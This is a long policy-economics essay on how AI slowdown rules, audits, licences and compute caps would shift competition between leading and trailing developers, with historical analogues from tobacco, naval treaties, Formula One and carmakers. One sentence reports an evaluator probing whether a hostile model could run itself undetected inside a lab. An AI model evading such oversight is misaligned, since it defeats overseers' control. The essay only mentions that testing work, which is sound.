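The Future Society concluded that these costs were negligible and recommended stricter rules. The costs are small, but the share is 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. Even an estimate from supporters of regulation therefore shows the pattern that critics worry about.

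Higher estimates of compliance costs exist for smaller projects. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000, or 17 percent of development costs. If both figures describe the same project, that project would cost about €2.4 million to develop, which is tiny by frontier standards.

Testing has probably become more expensive since 2023, because models now carry out long tasks that take a lot of compute to test. Cottier (2025) puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, running some AI agent tests once cost more than $1,000 in April 2026, and small changes in the software around the model can multiply the cost by ten. A developer that ran 50 such tests ten times each would spend at least $500,000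 on one model.

Evaluators who work inside a company cost more than occasional visitors. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, looking for ways that a hostile model could run itself there without getting caught. Amodei's plan calls for ongoing access. Ten permanent evaluators would cost about €4.25 million a year in pay alone, at the highest salary in The Future Society's estimate (about €425,000). Salaries may well have risen since that estimate.

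These figures suggest a total of several million dollars a year, and perhaps $20 million for a demanding system. Training a frontier model costs far more, so it is a much higher barrier than the audit. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers had once predicted models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion to train, and that they were now getting to that level. A $20 million bill is 20 percent, 2 percent and 0.2 percent of those amounts, respectively.

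The audit could matter more to companies that enter later, when entry costs less. In the earlier example of a newcomer, the cost of matching the leader's present model fell from $900 million to $100 million in two years. If the compliance bill stayed at $20 million, it would rise from about 2 percent of that cost to 20 percent. Rules that hardly affect today's frontier developers could therefore offset part of what newcomers gain from falling costs.

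### Ways to reduce the burden

The simplest way to spare small firms compliance costs is to regulate only developers above a threshold. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a threshold based on training compute lets regulators examine potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies and universities. A revenue threshold also limits the share of revenue that a fixed cost can take. Under SB 53's threshold, a $20 million compliance cost could take at most 4 percent of a large developer's revenue. That is still 40 times the share that a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay, so a threshold protects small firms better than it protects medium-sized ones.

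Regulators could also ask less of followers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much auditors can see and how far they have to trust the company. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and, soon, the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. They count models up to a year behind as frontier models, so a follower six months behind would still need an audit, but possibly a lighter one.

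Testing fees can rise with a firm's size. If a public testing body charged $200 a year for each research chip, a leader with 300,000 chips would pay $60 million, a follower with 100,000 would pay $20 million, and a newcomer with 10,000 would pay $2 million. Taxpayers could also cover part of the cost. Amodei wrote in June that governments and industry should make sure independent evaluators have enough money and access.

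Free or cheap outside testing would solve only part of the problem. The Future Society estimates that external evaluation makes up about an eighth of the compliance cost for the smallest model, and the developer's own tests and paperwork make up the rest. Standard forms and free testing software might help a small developer more than a lower testing fee.

Access to qualified testers may also matter more than money. Testing still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation with outside evaluators, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Brundage and colleagues see an urgent need to train many more auditors quickly without lowering standards. If a law made audits compulsory before there were enough auditors, the leader could book most of them in advance. Salop and Scheffman list competition for scarce inputs among the ways to raise rivals' costs, and the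 leader's bookings would have that effect even if it only wanted its own tests done on time. A public body could prevent this by reserving audit slots for smaller developers.

Audits might even help newcomers. A bank may hesitate to buy from a lab it has never heard of, much as websites dropped small vendors when the GDPR took effect. If auditors tested every developer to the same standard and published the results, the bank would have less reason to rely on a developer's reputation.

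### Licences

A licensing requirement can protect existing firms much more strongly than the cost of an audit can, because the authority can refuse a licence or take a long time to decide. Lower fees do not help a company that cannot get permission to operate. The airlines that never got a route between 1938 and 1971 could not have got one by paying more.

Delay alone can be expensive. Suppose a newcomer spends $40 million a month on staff and data centres and has to wait six months for permission to release its first model. The wait costs it $240 million, eight times the audit bill in the first example. The leader may have to wait just as long to release its next model, but it can keep selling the current one. An equal delay can therefore keep a new firm out even if it leaves the order of existing firms unchanged.

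A licence's terms determine how much it favours existing holders. The trucking licences that Stigler studied had a separate "grandfather" category for carriers already in business. An AI law would similarly favour the leaders if it automatically approved their existing models or required a record of safe operation that no newcomer could have. A limit on the number of licences would be worse still, because it would shut out even a newcomer whose model was safer than the leader's.

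A licence for each model, open to any developer that passes the same tests, would protect the leading firms much less. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models is closer to this kind of licence, and it would not also give approved developers legal immunity.

Regulators may still have good reason to examine an unknown developer more closely than one they have worked with for years. Congress could limit the resulting delay by setting a deadline for each decision and requiring written reasons for a refusal. But an agency without enough staff to meet the deadline would have to approve models it had not properly tested, or refuse some that were safe.

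## What firms accumulate during a slowdown and what follows when it ends

A cap on research leaves a developer with the same chips, staff and cash as before. In the chip example, cutting research from 60 to 15 percent of chips frees 135,000 of the leader's 300,000 chips and 45,000 of the follower's 100,000. How each firm uses the freed chips affects which is stronger when the limit ends.

### Where the freed compute goes

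Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that moves most of its research compute to serving customers. The figures are made up, and the rounded shares do not add up to exactly 100 percent.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
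| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Serving more customers also brings in data. Every task a customer's AI agent fails at could become training material, and a developer can store it until the limit ends. Larsen and Dean would make companies report how much customer traffic feeds into training, but those reports would probably not include data stored for later.

Some staff would turn to products or to making existing models cheaper to run. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* expresses doubt that people who can no longer scale up training could easily switch to algorithm research and speed it up.

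Developers can also keep buying chips. Under a 15 percent share cap, every 100 new chips add 15 to research immediately and another 45 when the cap ends. One option Westover suggests is limiting research to 10 percent of what a company spent on compute at the end of 2026. New chips would then add nothing to research while the limit lasted, but a company could still stockpile them for later.

### Why the leader might come out stronger

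Anthropic, the leader in late 2026, has more demand than it can serve cheaply. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). To meet this demand, it bought compute under short-term contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of the short-term compute at $5 billion. This expense helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million.

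Under a research cap, Anthropic could have served some of those customers with its own research chips. If that had cut its short-term bill by about a ninth, it would have erased the loss. A slowdown would also give Anthropic time to start using its own cheaper data centres before it had to race again.

The leader could probably sell much of the compute it freed, because other companies want it too. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that companies renting out AI chips say they have customers lined up for years, even though analysts have trimmed their construction forecasts.

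Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that safety concerns motivate the calls for pacing, but argues that slower progress would also solve business problems for the frontier labs. Models have improved so fast that several mismatches have built up around them, and a slowdown would give the labs time to reduce these. The labs could, for example, improve the *harness*, the software that connects a model to files and tools. Thompson argued in the spring that developers who build the model and harness together would earn more, because customers could not easily replace one part.

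A slowdown may also make capital cheaper for the leader. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 in the week before it announced its training delay, and they reached $98.85 on the news. To raise $10 billion, the company would have to sell about 120 million shares at $83 or 101 million at $98.85. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors who expected a slowdown to prolong a profitable lead would offer the leader better terms.

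The leader can turn this money into a resource advantage. Suppose both firms in the example start with 100,000 chips, and the leader earns an extra $100 million a month because its model is better. In a year, it can buy 30,000 more chips at $40,000 each, including the building and power. Its research would then be 14 percent faster than the follower's, by the square-root rule. A slowdown gives the leader more months of this extra income, and so more chips, before it reaches a given level of capability.

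### Why the lead might lose its value

All of this assumes that customers keep paying more for the leader's model. If every developer moved as much compute to customers as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, supply would grow to 2.7 times its old level. A 63 percent fall in price would then cancel the gain in revenue, even if the developers sold all of it.

Followers could force such a fall if they reached similar quality. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Thompson that the company's harness rotates through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and that customers can add an open-weight model they have tuned. A customer with this kind of harness can switch to a cheaper model without rebuilding everything around it. Thompson has become less sure of his argument for the model companies' harnesses.

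Anthropic already faces some pressure on prices. Between the second and third quarters, while its models were still improving quickly, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue, or a little over 3 percent of what it would otherwise have earned.

The larger danger is that firms will have to pay for growth that does not arrive. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total.

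Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew 47 percent in that quarter, and if it kept growing at that quarterly pace for a year, the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. But quarterly growth had already fallen from 144 percent without any legal limit on models. Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit covers only about a sixth of the commitments.

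In *The Compute Crunch*, Ojha paraphrases Amodei's warning that a company can go bankrupt if it overbuilds on overly optimistic assumptions and demand arrives a year late. A slowdown could cause such a delay if customers are waiting for abilities that today's models lack.

Rented servers keep costing money when training pauses, according to Faisal (2026) in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, and smaller developers have begun to run into this problem. Brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to get rid of rented servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Faisal adds that one of these start-ups earns tens of millions of dollars a month and that prices for multi-year rentals are falling.

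A research cap would put many more chips on the rental market. If rental prices fell by 40 percent, a follower without long contracts could rent 100,000 chips for what 60,000 used to cost, while a leader with long contracts kept paying the old price. But a follower with long contracts and little cash might fail before the leader did. The advantage would go to companies with small commitments, whether they were ahead or behind.

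The outcome depends largely on the type of rule. A cap that preserves a 6-unit gap leaves the leader with a better model to sell for as long as the cap lasts. A ceiling at the leader's level removes that gap in 6 months, while the leader's contracts continue. Because chips are in such demand, a short, proportional slowdown would probably strengthen Anthropic's finances. A long slowdown or a ceiling could make its commitments hard to meet.

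### How an overhang builds up

During a slowdown, a developer cannot turn all its inputs into capability, but the inputs keep growing. Chipmakers design better chips, researchers publish better methods, and the developer accumulates data and money. The longer the slowdown lasts, the bigger the jump the developer can make when it ends. It can then start a much larger training run with better methods, and its capability rises quickly. Once it has used up what it accumulated, it can advance only as fast as new inputs arrive.

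In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes how a similar one-time jump could occur without a slowdown rule. One possible explanation for Anthropic's rapid gains with its Mythos model is that the company increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Such an increase brings forward progress that would have come later, and a developer cannot keep repeating it.

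AI Impacts describes two extremes for what could happen when a slowdown ends. Suppose a firm spends a year at half speed and gains 6 units of progress instead of 12. At one extreme, it soon regains the missing 6 and the slowdown causes no lasting delay. At the other, it returns to its old speed and stays 6 units below where it would have been. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between these extremes, but does not know where and doubts that history offers a good comparison.

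There are several reasons to expect only a partial recovery:

- Developers learn from each training run. One with 10^28 operations should go better if the developer did one with 10^27 a year earlier.
- Some discoveries need scale. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. A developer limited to small runs might not notice their value.
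- The search for algorithms needs compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. If a cap halves that growth rate, a year brings a factor of only 1.9. The developer can make up for missing chips by buying more, but it cannot buy experiments that nobody ran.
- Investors may leave. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress.
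- Customers may have contracts for the chips that a developer wants to move back to research.

wolajacy's argument is much stronger for a full pause than for a cap under which revenue keeps growing. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* expects the effect on inputs to depend on the length of the rule. Six months would barely affect hardware progress, but five years of weaker demand could slow it, because chipmakers improve partly by producing in volume. The overhang would then grow more slowly.

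A developer can recover the most lost progress when a rule delays training but not research, as with Anthropic's six-week delay in Lifland's model. It can recover less after a cap on research, because the cap prevents some discoveries.

### The two firms after the rule expires

Suppose the rule is a one-year, 15 percent share cap, and that each firm then quickly recovers half the progress it lost. The leader starts 6 units ahead, and neither firm buys more chips. In the first case, both firms have 100,000 chips, and in the second, the leader has 300,000.

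| Date | Gap and time lead with equal stocks | Gap and time lead with stocks of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the rule | 6 units, 6 months | 6 units, 6 months |
| Last day of the rule | 6 units, 12 months | 10.4 units, 20.8 months |
| After the recovery | 6 units, 6 months | 12.6 units, 12.6 months |
| One year after that | 6 units, 6 months | 21.4 units, 21.4 months |
| Two years without any rule | 6 units, 6 months | 23.6 units, 23.6 months |

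With equal stocks, the slowdown has no lasting effect on the gap or the time lead. Both firms recover 3 units and return to 1 unit a month. With stocks of 3 to 1, the leader recovers 5.2 units and the follower 3, because the leader lost more progress during the year. The follower ends up slightly closer than it would have been without the rule, but it is still falling further behind.

Under an absolute cap of 45,000 research chips, the gap is still 6 units after a year, but the leader has lost 10.4 units of progress and the follower only 1.6. If each recovers half of its lost progress soon after the cap ends, the gap widens to 10.4 units. The leader also regains its full speed advantage.

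A follower that reached the leader's level under a ceiling could lose that position in the same way. If the leader's stock were three times the follower's, the leader would be 6 units ahead again about 8 months after the ceiling ended, even if neither firm had stored any progress. Neither firm would have an obvious advantage if their stocks were equal.

Real compute ratios can be much larger than 3 to 1. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the square-root rule, a tenfold advantage makes research about 3.2 times as fast. Followers at that disadvantage would depend heavily on spillover after a release.

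The leader in capability does not always have the most chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic had significantly fewer. If the follower in the example had the 300,000 chips and the leader had the 100,000, the follower would overtake the leader after about eight months without a rule. Under the share cap, the follower would still be 1.6 units behind at the end of the year, and would take the lead only when both firms recovered their lost progress. The rule would therefore protect the leader for about four months.

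### When recursive self-improvement follows

A lead at release may matter far more if AI models are about to take over most AI research. Suppose, in the case of equal stocks, that research becomes five times as fast once a developer's model passes a threshold 3 units above the leader's level after the recovery. The leader gets there in 3 months and the follower in 9. During the 6 months in between, the leader gains 5 units a month, so its lead grows from 6 units at release to 30 when the follower reaches the threshold.

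The time lead is still 6 months, as in the neutral case. The argument for a lasting advantage therefore holds only if the leader can do something with a 30-unit gap that it could not do with a 6-unit gap, such as win nearly all customers or take control of the chip supply.

It also assumes that followers cannot copy much. In the earlier version with spillover, a follower closes a tenth of the gap each month, so a follower 30 units behind would gain 3 units a month from the leader's work. The leader could prevent much of this copying by keeping its new models private.

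Compute could matter more than which firm is ahead when a slowdown ends. If AI researchers need many chips for their experiments, a follower with more chips might pass the leader. In Gan's model of a three-year pause, the side with more compute was behind when work resumed but still finished first.

Finally, the argument holds only if no other limit remains after a compute cap ends. If waiting periods like those Amodei proposes stayed in force, the fivefold acceleration might never happen, or might begin under rules that slowed both firms.

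### Ways to end the rule

A limit can end suddenly when it expires, when developers meet a condition, or when a legislature or court removes it. AI Impacts adds that a government might repeal it after a shock like the Soviet launch of Sputnik, if a rival country seemed to be pulling ahead.

If firms know in advance when the limit will end, they can all prepare. The leader can order chips for delivery just before then, collect training data, and have its largest run ready to start. Followers can do the same only if they can afford chips that will earn little until the limit ends. An unexpected repeal favours firms that already have chips they can quickly reassign.

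The size of the overhang also affects whether the rule lasts until its planned end. As chips and methods improve, exceeding the limit becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* points out that each of them would also gain more by breaking the rule.

Raising the cap gradually releases the overhang in smaller amounts. AI Impacts prefers this, or continued audits of training runs, to a cap that expires. Leicht likewise considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position, and sees more promise in a pace that governments can adjust.

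Gradually raising a share cap speeds up both firms in the same proportion, so it affects when they advance more than which one leads. A gradual rise in an absolute cap helps the follower for longer. Suppose the stocks are 3 to 1 and the limit rises every three months, from 45,000 research chips to 60,000, 90,000, 120,000 and 150,000, before being removed. The follower returns to full speed after the first step because it uses only 60,000 research chips. Over that year, the leader gains 3.7 units on the follower, compared with 8.8 after a sudden end. Neither figure includes recovered progress.

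A tax on research compute can become less restrictive even if nobody changes it, because developers will pay more for compute as it becomes more useful to them. That reduces the overhang, but it also weakens the slowdown, and the richest developer can afford to speed up first.

Governments could instead end the limit when developers show that faster progress would be safe. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a higher research cap for any company with an approved safety case. Safety work done during the slowdown would then have commercial value, and the leader in the chip example could devote three times as many chips to it as the follower.

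The order in which a regulator lets firms return to full speed could matter a great deal. Suppose the firms have equal stocks, and the leader gets permission after 12 months and the follower after 15. The leader recovers its 3 units first and moves twice as fast as the follower for three months, so the gap reaches 10.5 units. The gap falls to about 6.8 units once the follower recovers half of its lost progress. If the follower instead gets permission three months before the leader, it is only 1.5 units behind when the leader's limit ends. If research sped up sharply in those three months, the order could determine which firm ends up ahead.

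Auditors could also favour one company under any safety-case rule. Westover adds that such a rule could hold developers back too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

Setting a single condition for all firms would avoid the problem of which may speed up first. For example, the cap could rise for everyone once an independent body had found that a safety method worked and its inventor had published it. But a leader that was making good money under the cap would have little reason to produce the evidence quickly, since the cap would rise for its rivals too.

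## Earlier cases in which competitors were held back equally

Nobody has imposed an equal slowdown on AI developers, so the only precedents come from other fields. The data protection law and cement permits discussed earlier mainly made it more expensive to compete. A ban on cigarette advertising, a naval treaty, Formula One's engine rules and secret agreements among carmakers are closer to a slowdown, because they limited what competitors could do. None of them closely resembles AI development, and people tend to remember such cases because something went wrong. They are therefore more useful for identifying how a slowdown could help or hurt the leading firms than for estimating how likely either outcome is.

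### Cigarette advertising on television and radio

The United States banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio on January 2, 1971, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. The ban applied equally to every company. In July 1969, the cigarette companies had offered to stop broadcast advertising together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress refused the exemption and passed the ban.

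The companies had a commercial reason to want a joint limit on advertising. From 1968 to 1970, a federal rule known as the Fairness Doctrine made broadcasters carry anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette advertisements. According to a 1979 article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6 percent a year in that period, while the companies competed for a shrinking market with ever more advertising. The ban ended that competition on the air. It also ended most of the anti-smoking messages, because broadcasters no longer had cigarette advertisements to balance. Sales then rose for a while.

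Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several indicators of competition before and after the 1971 ban and concluded that it had reduced competition among cigarette companies, while the industry's profits rose. Gallet (1999), in *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior*, agrees that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban, although he found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand. Brand loyalty may explain the drop in competition, since Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that smokers were much more likely to stick to their usual brand after the ban.

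The evidence on profits is disputed. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) studied tobacco companies' share prices and reached much the same conclusion as Eckard, but Lamdin (1999) also studied share prices and found no gain. All these studies compare one industry before and after a single date, and the anti-smoking messages disappeared at almost the same time as the advertisements.

A similar ban in Quebec, on advertising directed at children, supports the idea that such a rule favours familiar brands. Clark, in *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry*, found that older, better-known cereals gained market share there at the expense of newer ones.

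Even so, the American ban on television advertising did not fix the ranking of the cigarette companies. R. J. Reynolds had about a third of the market in 1970 and Philip Morris about a sixth, but Philip Morris overtook Reynolds in 1983. Philip Morris had already been growing quickly in the 1960s, and nobody knows whether it would have taken the lead sooner if television advertising had continued. Evidently, a rule can reduce competition and still allow a strong follower to overtake the leader.

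The companies soon put the money they saved into other advertising, such as print. *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) shows that their total advertising spending fell sharply at first but passed its old level within five years. The journal version attributes 74 percent of the later increase to the way competition in the industry developed over time and 26 percent to learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media. Companies also competed more on price, and starting in 1980 Liggett, one of the smallest, won back some customers with cheap generic cigarettes.

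The ban restricted how companies sold cigarettes, not how they developed them, so it is a better guide to limits on releasing AI models than to a cap on research. A follower with a better product needs a way to tell customers about it. If a rule allowed each developer only one release a year, followers would have fewer chances to win customers from a familiar supplier, even if their research continued as before.

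### Battleships after 1922

In February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped the total weight of each country's battleships and battlecruisers and, with a few exceptions, barred the five countries from building new ones for ten years.

| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) |
|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 |
| United States | 525,000 |
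| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

Britain had the largest fleet when the negotiations began, but the United States had the most money and more than a dozen capital ships under construction. If Congress had paid to finish them all, the United States would probably have had the world's strongest battle fleet within a few years. The treaty set equal limits for the two countries, which protected Britain from being overtaken by a richer rival. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total and got 60. American codebreakers had been reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew Japan would accept the lower figure.

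The ranking of navies by capital ships then stayed the same while the treaty was in force. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause in construction to the end of 1936, and no country overtook another by building battleships.

The rivalry then moved to cruisers, which the Washington treaty limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but not in number. Navies treated these limits as targets, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cap on the total. By April 1930, Japan had eight cruisers with roughly 8-inch guns in service and the United States had two. Japan was still behind in battleships, whose total tonnage the treaty restricted, but it had taken the lead in these cruisers, partly because Congress had been slow to fund ships the treaty allowed.

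Aircraft carriers also benefited, because the treaty let the United States and Japan convert some of the large hulls they would otherwise have had to scrap. These became the *Lexington*, *Saratoga*, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to stay within that limit. The 1930 treaty closed this loophole and set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. California's SB 27 exempts models trained on less than 10^25 operations, which gives developers a similar incentive to stay below the threshold.

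Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which then expired at the end of 1936. Japan had already begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, though the treaty's limit was 35,000. But once the limits ended, American industry mattered more than Japan's early start. In July 1940, Congress authorized expanding the navy by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match.

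It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. The navies might have kept the same ranking without it if Congress had refused to finish the American ships, and Japan was already spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy in 1921. Historians have no similar navies outside the treaty to compare with these, whereas economists can compare Quebec with the rest of Canada.

AI developers are companies with customers, and no current proposal gives each of them a fixed share of the industry's total. A cap on the share of its compute that each developer can use for research would preserve the ratio between two developers only until one of them bought more chips, whereas Japan could not earn a larger quota by growing. The treaty is more similar to AI pacing in what it left out. It limited the ships that governments considered most important in 1922, but by 1942 carriers were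 deciding battles in the Pacific. If a rule limited large training runs, developers could put their money into smaller models, better algorithms or teams of agents, and a developer that was behind might be better at those.

### Formula One engines since 2014

When Formula One introduced new hybrid engines in 2014, each manufacturer had to submit its design to the sport's governing body, the FIA, before the season, and could then make only limited changes. For 2015, the FIA divided the engine into parts worth 66 tokens and let each existing manufacturer use 32 of them on upgrades. Honda, which joined that year, got nine tokens during the season, the average number its rivals had left.

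Mercedes had the best engine when Formula 1's token system began limiting engine changes. Its own team won 51 of the 59 races from 2014 to 2016. Competitors complained that the system kept them from correcting their early mistakes, and the sport abolished it for 2017. Over the next four seasons, Mercedes still won every championship, but its share of race wins fell from 86 percent to 65 percent (51 of 79).

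The engine clearly mattered, since Williams finished ninth in 2013, switched from Renault engines to Mercedes ones, and finished third in 2014. But McLaren had the same Mercedes engine that year and came only fifth, so some of Mercedes's success came from the rest of its car. Mercedes's lower share of wins after 2016 is only weak evidence against the token system, because the rules for car bodies and tyres changed at the same time. The limits probably prolonged an advantage that Mercedes had earned before they took effect.

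A stricter freeze on engine development lasted from 2022 to 2025, but the order of the teams still changed considerably. Red Bull won the first two team championships of that period and McLaren won the next two, through better car design. Renault believed its engine lacked power and asked for help in 2023, but its rivals did not agree. In 2024 it announced that it would stop making Formula One engines after 2025. Money and other plans probably contributed to that decision, but a manufacturer that is behind and is not allowed to improve its engine has little reason to stay.

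When the sport introduced another generation of engines in 2026, it kept strict limits on changes, as PlanetF1's *Explained* describes, but added a way to catch up. The aim, according to RACER's *F1 agrees more relief for struggling 2026 power unit manufacturers* (2025), was to prevent an engine from becoming locked into being particularly uncompetitive. The FIA measures each combustion engine over set periods of the season and helps any manufacturer at least 2 percent behind the best. FIA's *Power Ups* (2026) gives the allowances:

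| How far behind the best engine | Extra upgrades | Extra spending per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 percent | One this season, one next season | Up to $3 million |
| 4 to 6 percent | Two this season, two next season | Up to $4.65 million |
| 6 to 8 percent | Two this season, two next season | Up to $6.35 million |
| 8 to 10 percent | Two this season, two next season | Up to $8 million |
| 10 percent or more | Two this season, two next season | Up to $11 million |

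In 2026 only, a manufacturer at least 10 percent behind could also borrow up to $8 million from its future spending limits. *FIA expands engine catch-up rules amid Honda crisis* (2026) reports that the FIA widened the scheme in May and that Honda, and possibly Ferrari, stood to gain. The FIA's Nikolas Tombazis said the scheme does not make a slow engine faster and that a manufacturer "will still need to make the best engine in order to win". The scheme is in its first season, so it is too early to judge whether it helps trailing manufacturers catch up sooner.

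The Formula One engine freeze is a closer parallel to slowing AI than the cigarette and warship cases are, because it directly restricted the development of a technology. But Formula One's regulator can enforce a freeze on every competitor in the world, and the engines improve by only a few percent a year.

### Catch-up allowances for AI developers

In the two-firm example, an allowance like this could shrink the lead, but only to the threshold at which the allowance ends. Both firms have 100,000 chips, the leader is 6 units ahead, and a share cap lets each use 15 percent of its chips for research. Both gain half a unit a month under the square-root rule. If any developer at least 4 units behind may instead use 30 percent, the follower gains about 0.71 units a month, and the gap shrinks to 4 units in about ten months. The allowance then ends and the gap stays at 4 units, which is a time lead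 of 8 months at the capped speed instead of 12.

A follower with fewer chips than the leader would need a larger research allowance. If the leader had three times as many chips, the follower would have to use 45 percent of its own for research to keep pace.

Since 2021, Formula One has given teams that finish lower in the championship more time for aerodynamic testing. From 2022, the champion got 70 percent of a standard amount and the tenth-placed team 115 percent, with equal steps in between. A regulator could cap research compute by rank in the same way, which would keep narrowing the gap after the follower got close.

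An allowance for followers is attractive because it does not directly speed up the most capable developer. But it brings more companies close to a dangerous level of capability, and in the race model of Armstrong and co-authors, the leader is less careful when its lead is smaller.

Measuring how far behind a competitor is would be harder in AI than in motor racing. The FIA admits that its index covers only the combustion engine and leaves out the battery system, which is also crucial to the power unit. Different tests put the same Chinese model either two or eight months behind, so an AI regulator would have to choose among them. A developer could also look further behind than it was by keeping its best model private.

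### Carmakers that agreed to hold back

In the naval and motor-racing cases, competitors followed published rules. Carmakers on both sides of the Atlantic made private agreements.

In 1953, the large American carmakers began to cooperate on reducing exhaust pollution, and soon agreed to share patents without charge. The Justice Department sued their trade association and the four largest companies in January 1969. It alleged that they had used the cooperation to avoid competing, by agreeing not to install equipment before a common date. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt. The settlement barred them from restraining each other's work on pollution controls and made them license their patents to others.

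The best evidence that the agreement delayed the technology comes from California. In early 1964, the carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June, the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and this approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. By August, the carmakers had found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

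The European case has firmer evidence of an agreement, because the companies admitted it. In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded from 2009 to 2014 on cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and assured each other that nobody would clean exhaust better than the law required. Volkswagen and BMW paid a total of about €875 million in fines, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

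The AdBlue case was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, not on price fixing or market division. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck. An agreement among AI developers on a common safety test would resemble the filler neck agreement, while an agreement not to exceed some level of capability would be much more like the one on AdBlue tank sizes.

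Neither agreement visibly changed the ranking of the companies. General Motors was the largest American carmaker before, during and after the cooperation, and companies kept competing on price, styling and power. No member could gain a reputation for clean cars, which left that opportunity to outsiders such as Honda, whose engine met the tougher American limits for 1975 without a catalytic converter.

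Like AI developers, the carmakers were close commercial rivals that considered holding back a technology together. But faster progress on exhaust controls would have benefited the public by making the air cleaner, whereas supporters of AI pacing think faster AI progress could be catastrophic.

### Why competition law forbids joint slowdowns

A company improves its product largely because it fears that a rival will do so first. An agreement to slow down removes that fear. Customers then get a worse product than they otherwise would, even if the price stays the same, and they may never know it.

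American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. European law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit technical development.

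A good motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978, an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law, which rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court. A company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused.

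The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In a proposal that Felstead discusses, Alaga and Schuett recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities and having all developers stop work on similar models when one fails.

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and so little legal risk, but also little reason for any of them to expect the others to stop.
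- If they sign a common agreement, it may count as an illegal limit on output.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops its rivals.

The commitments and checks that would make a pause credible are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

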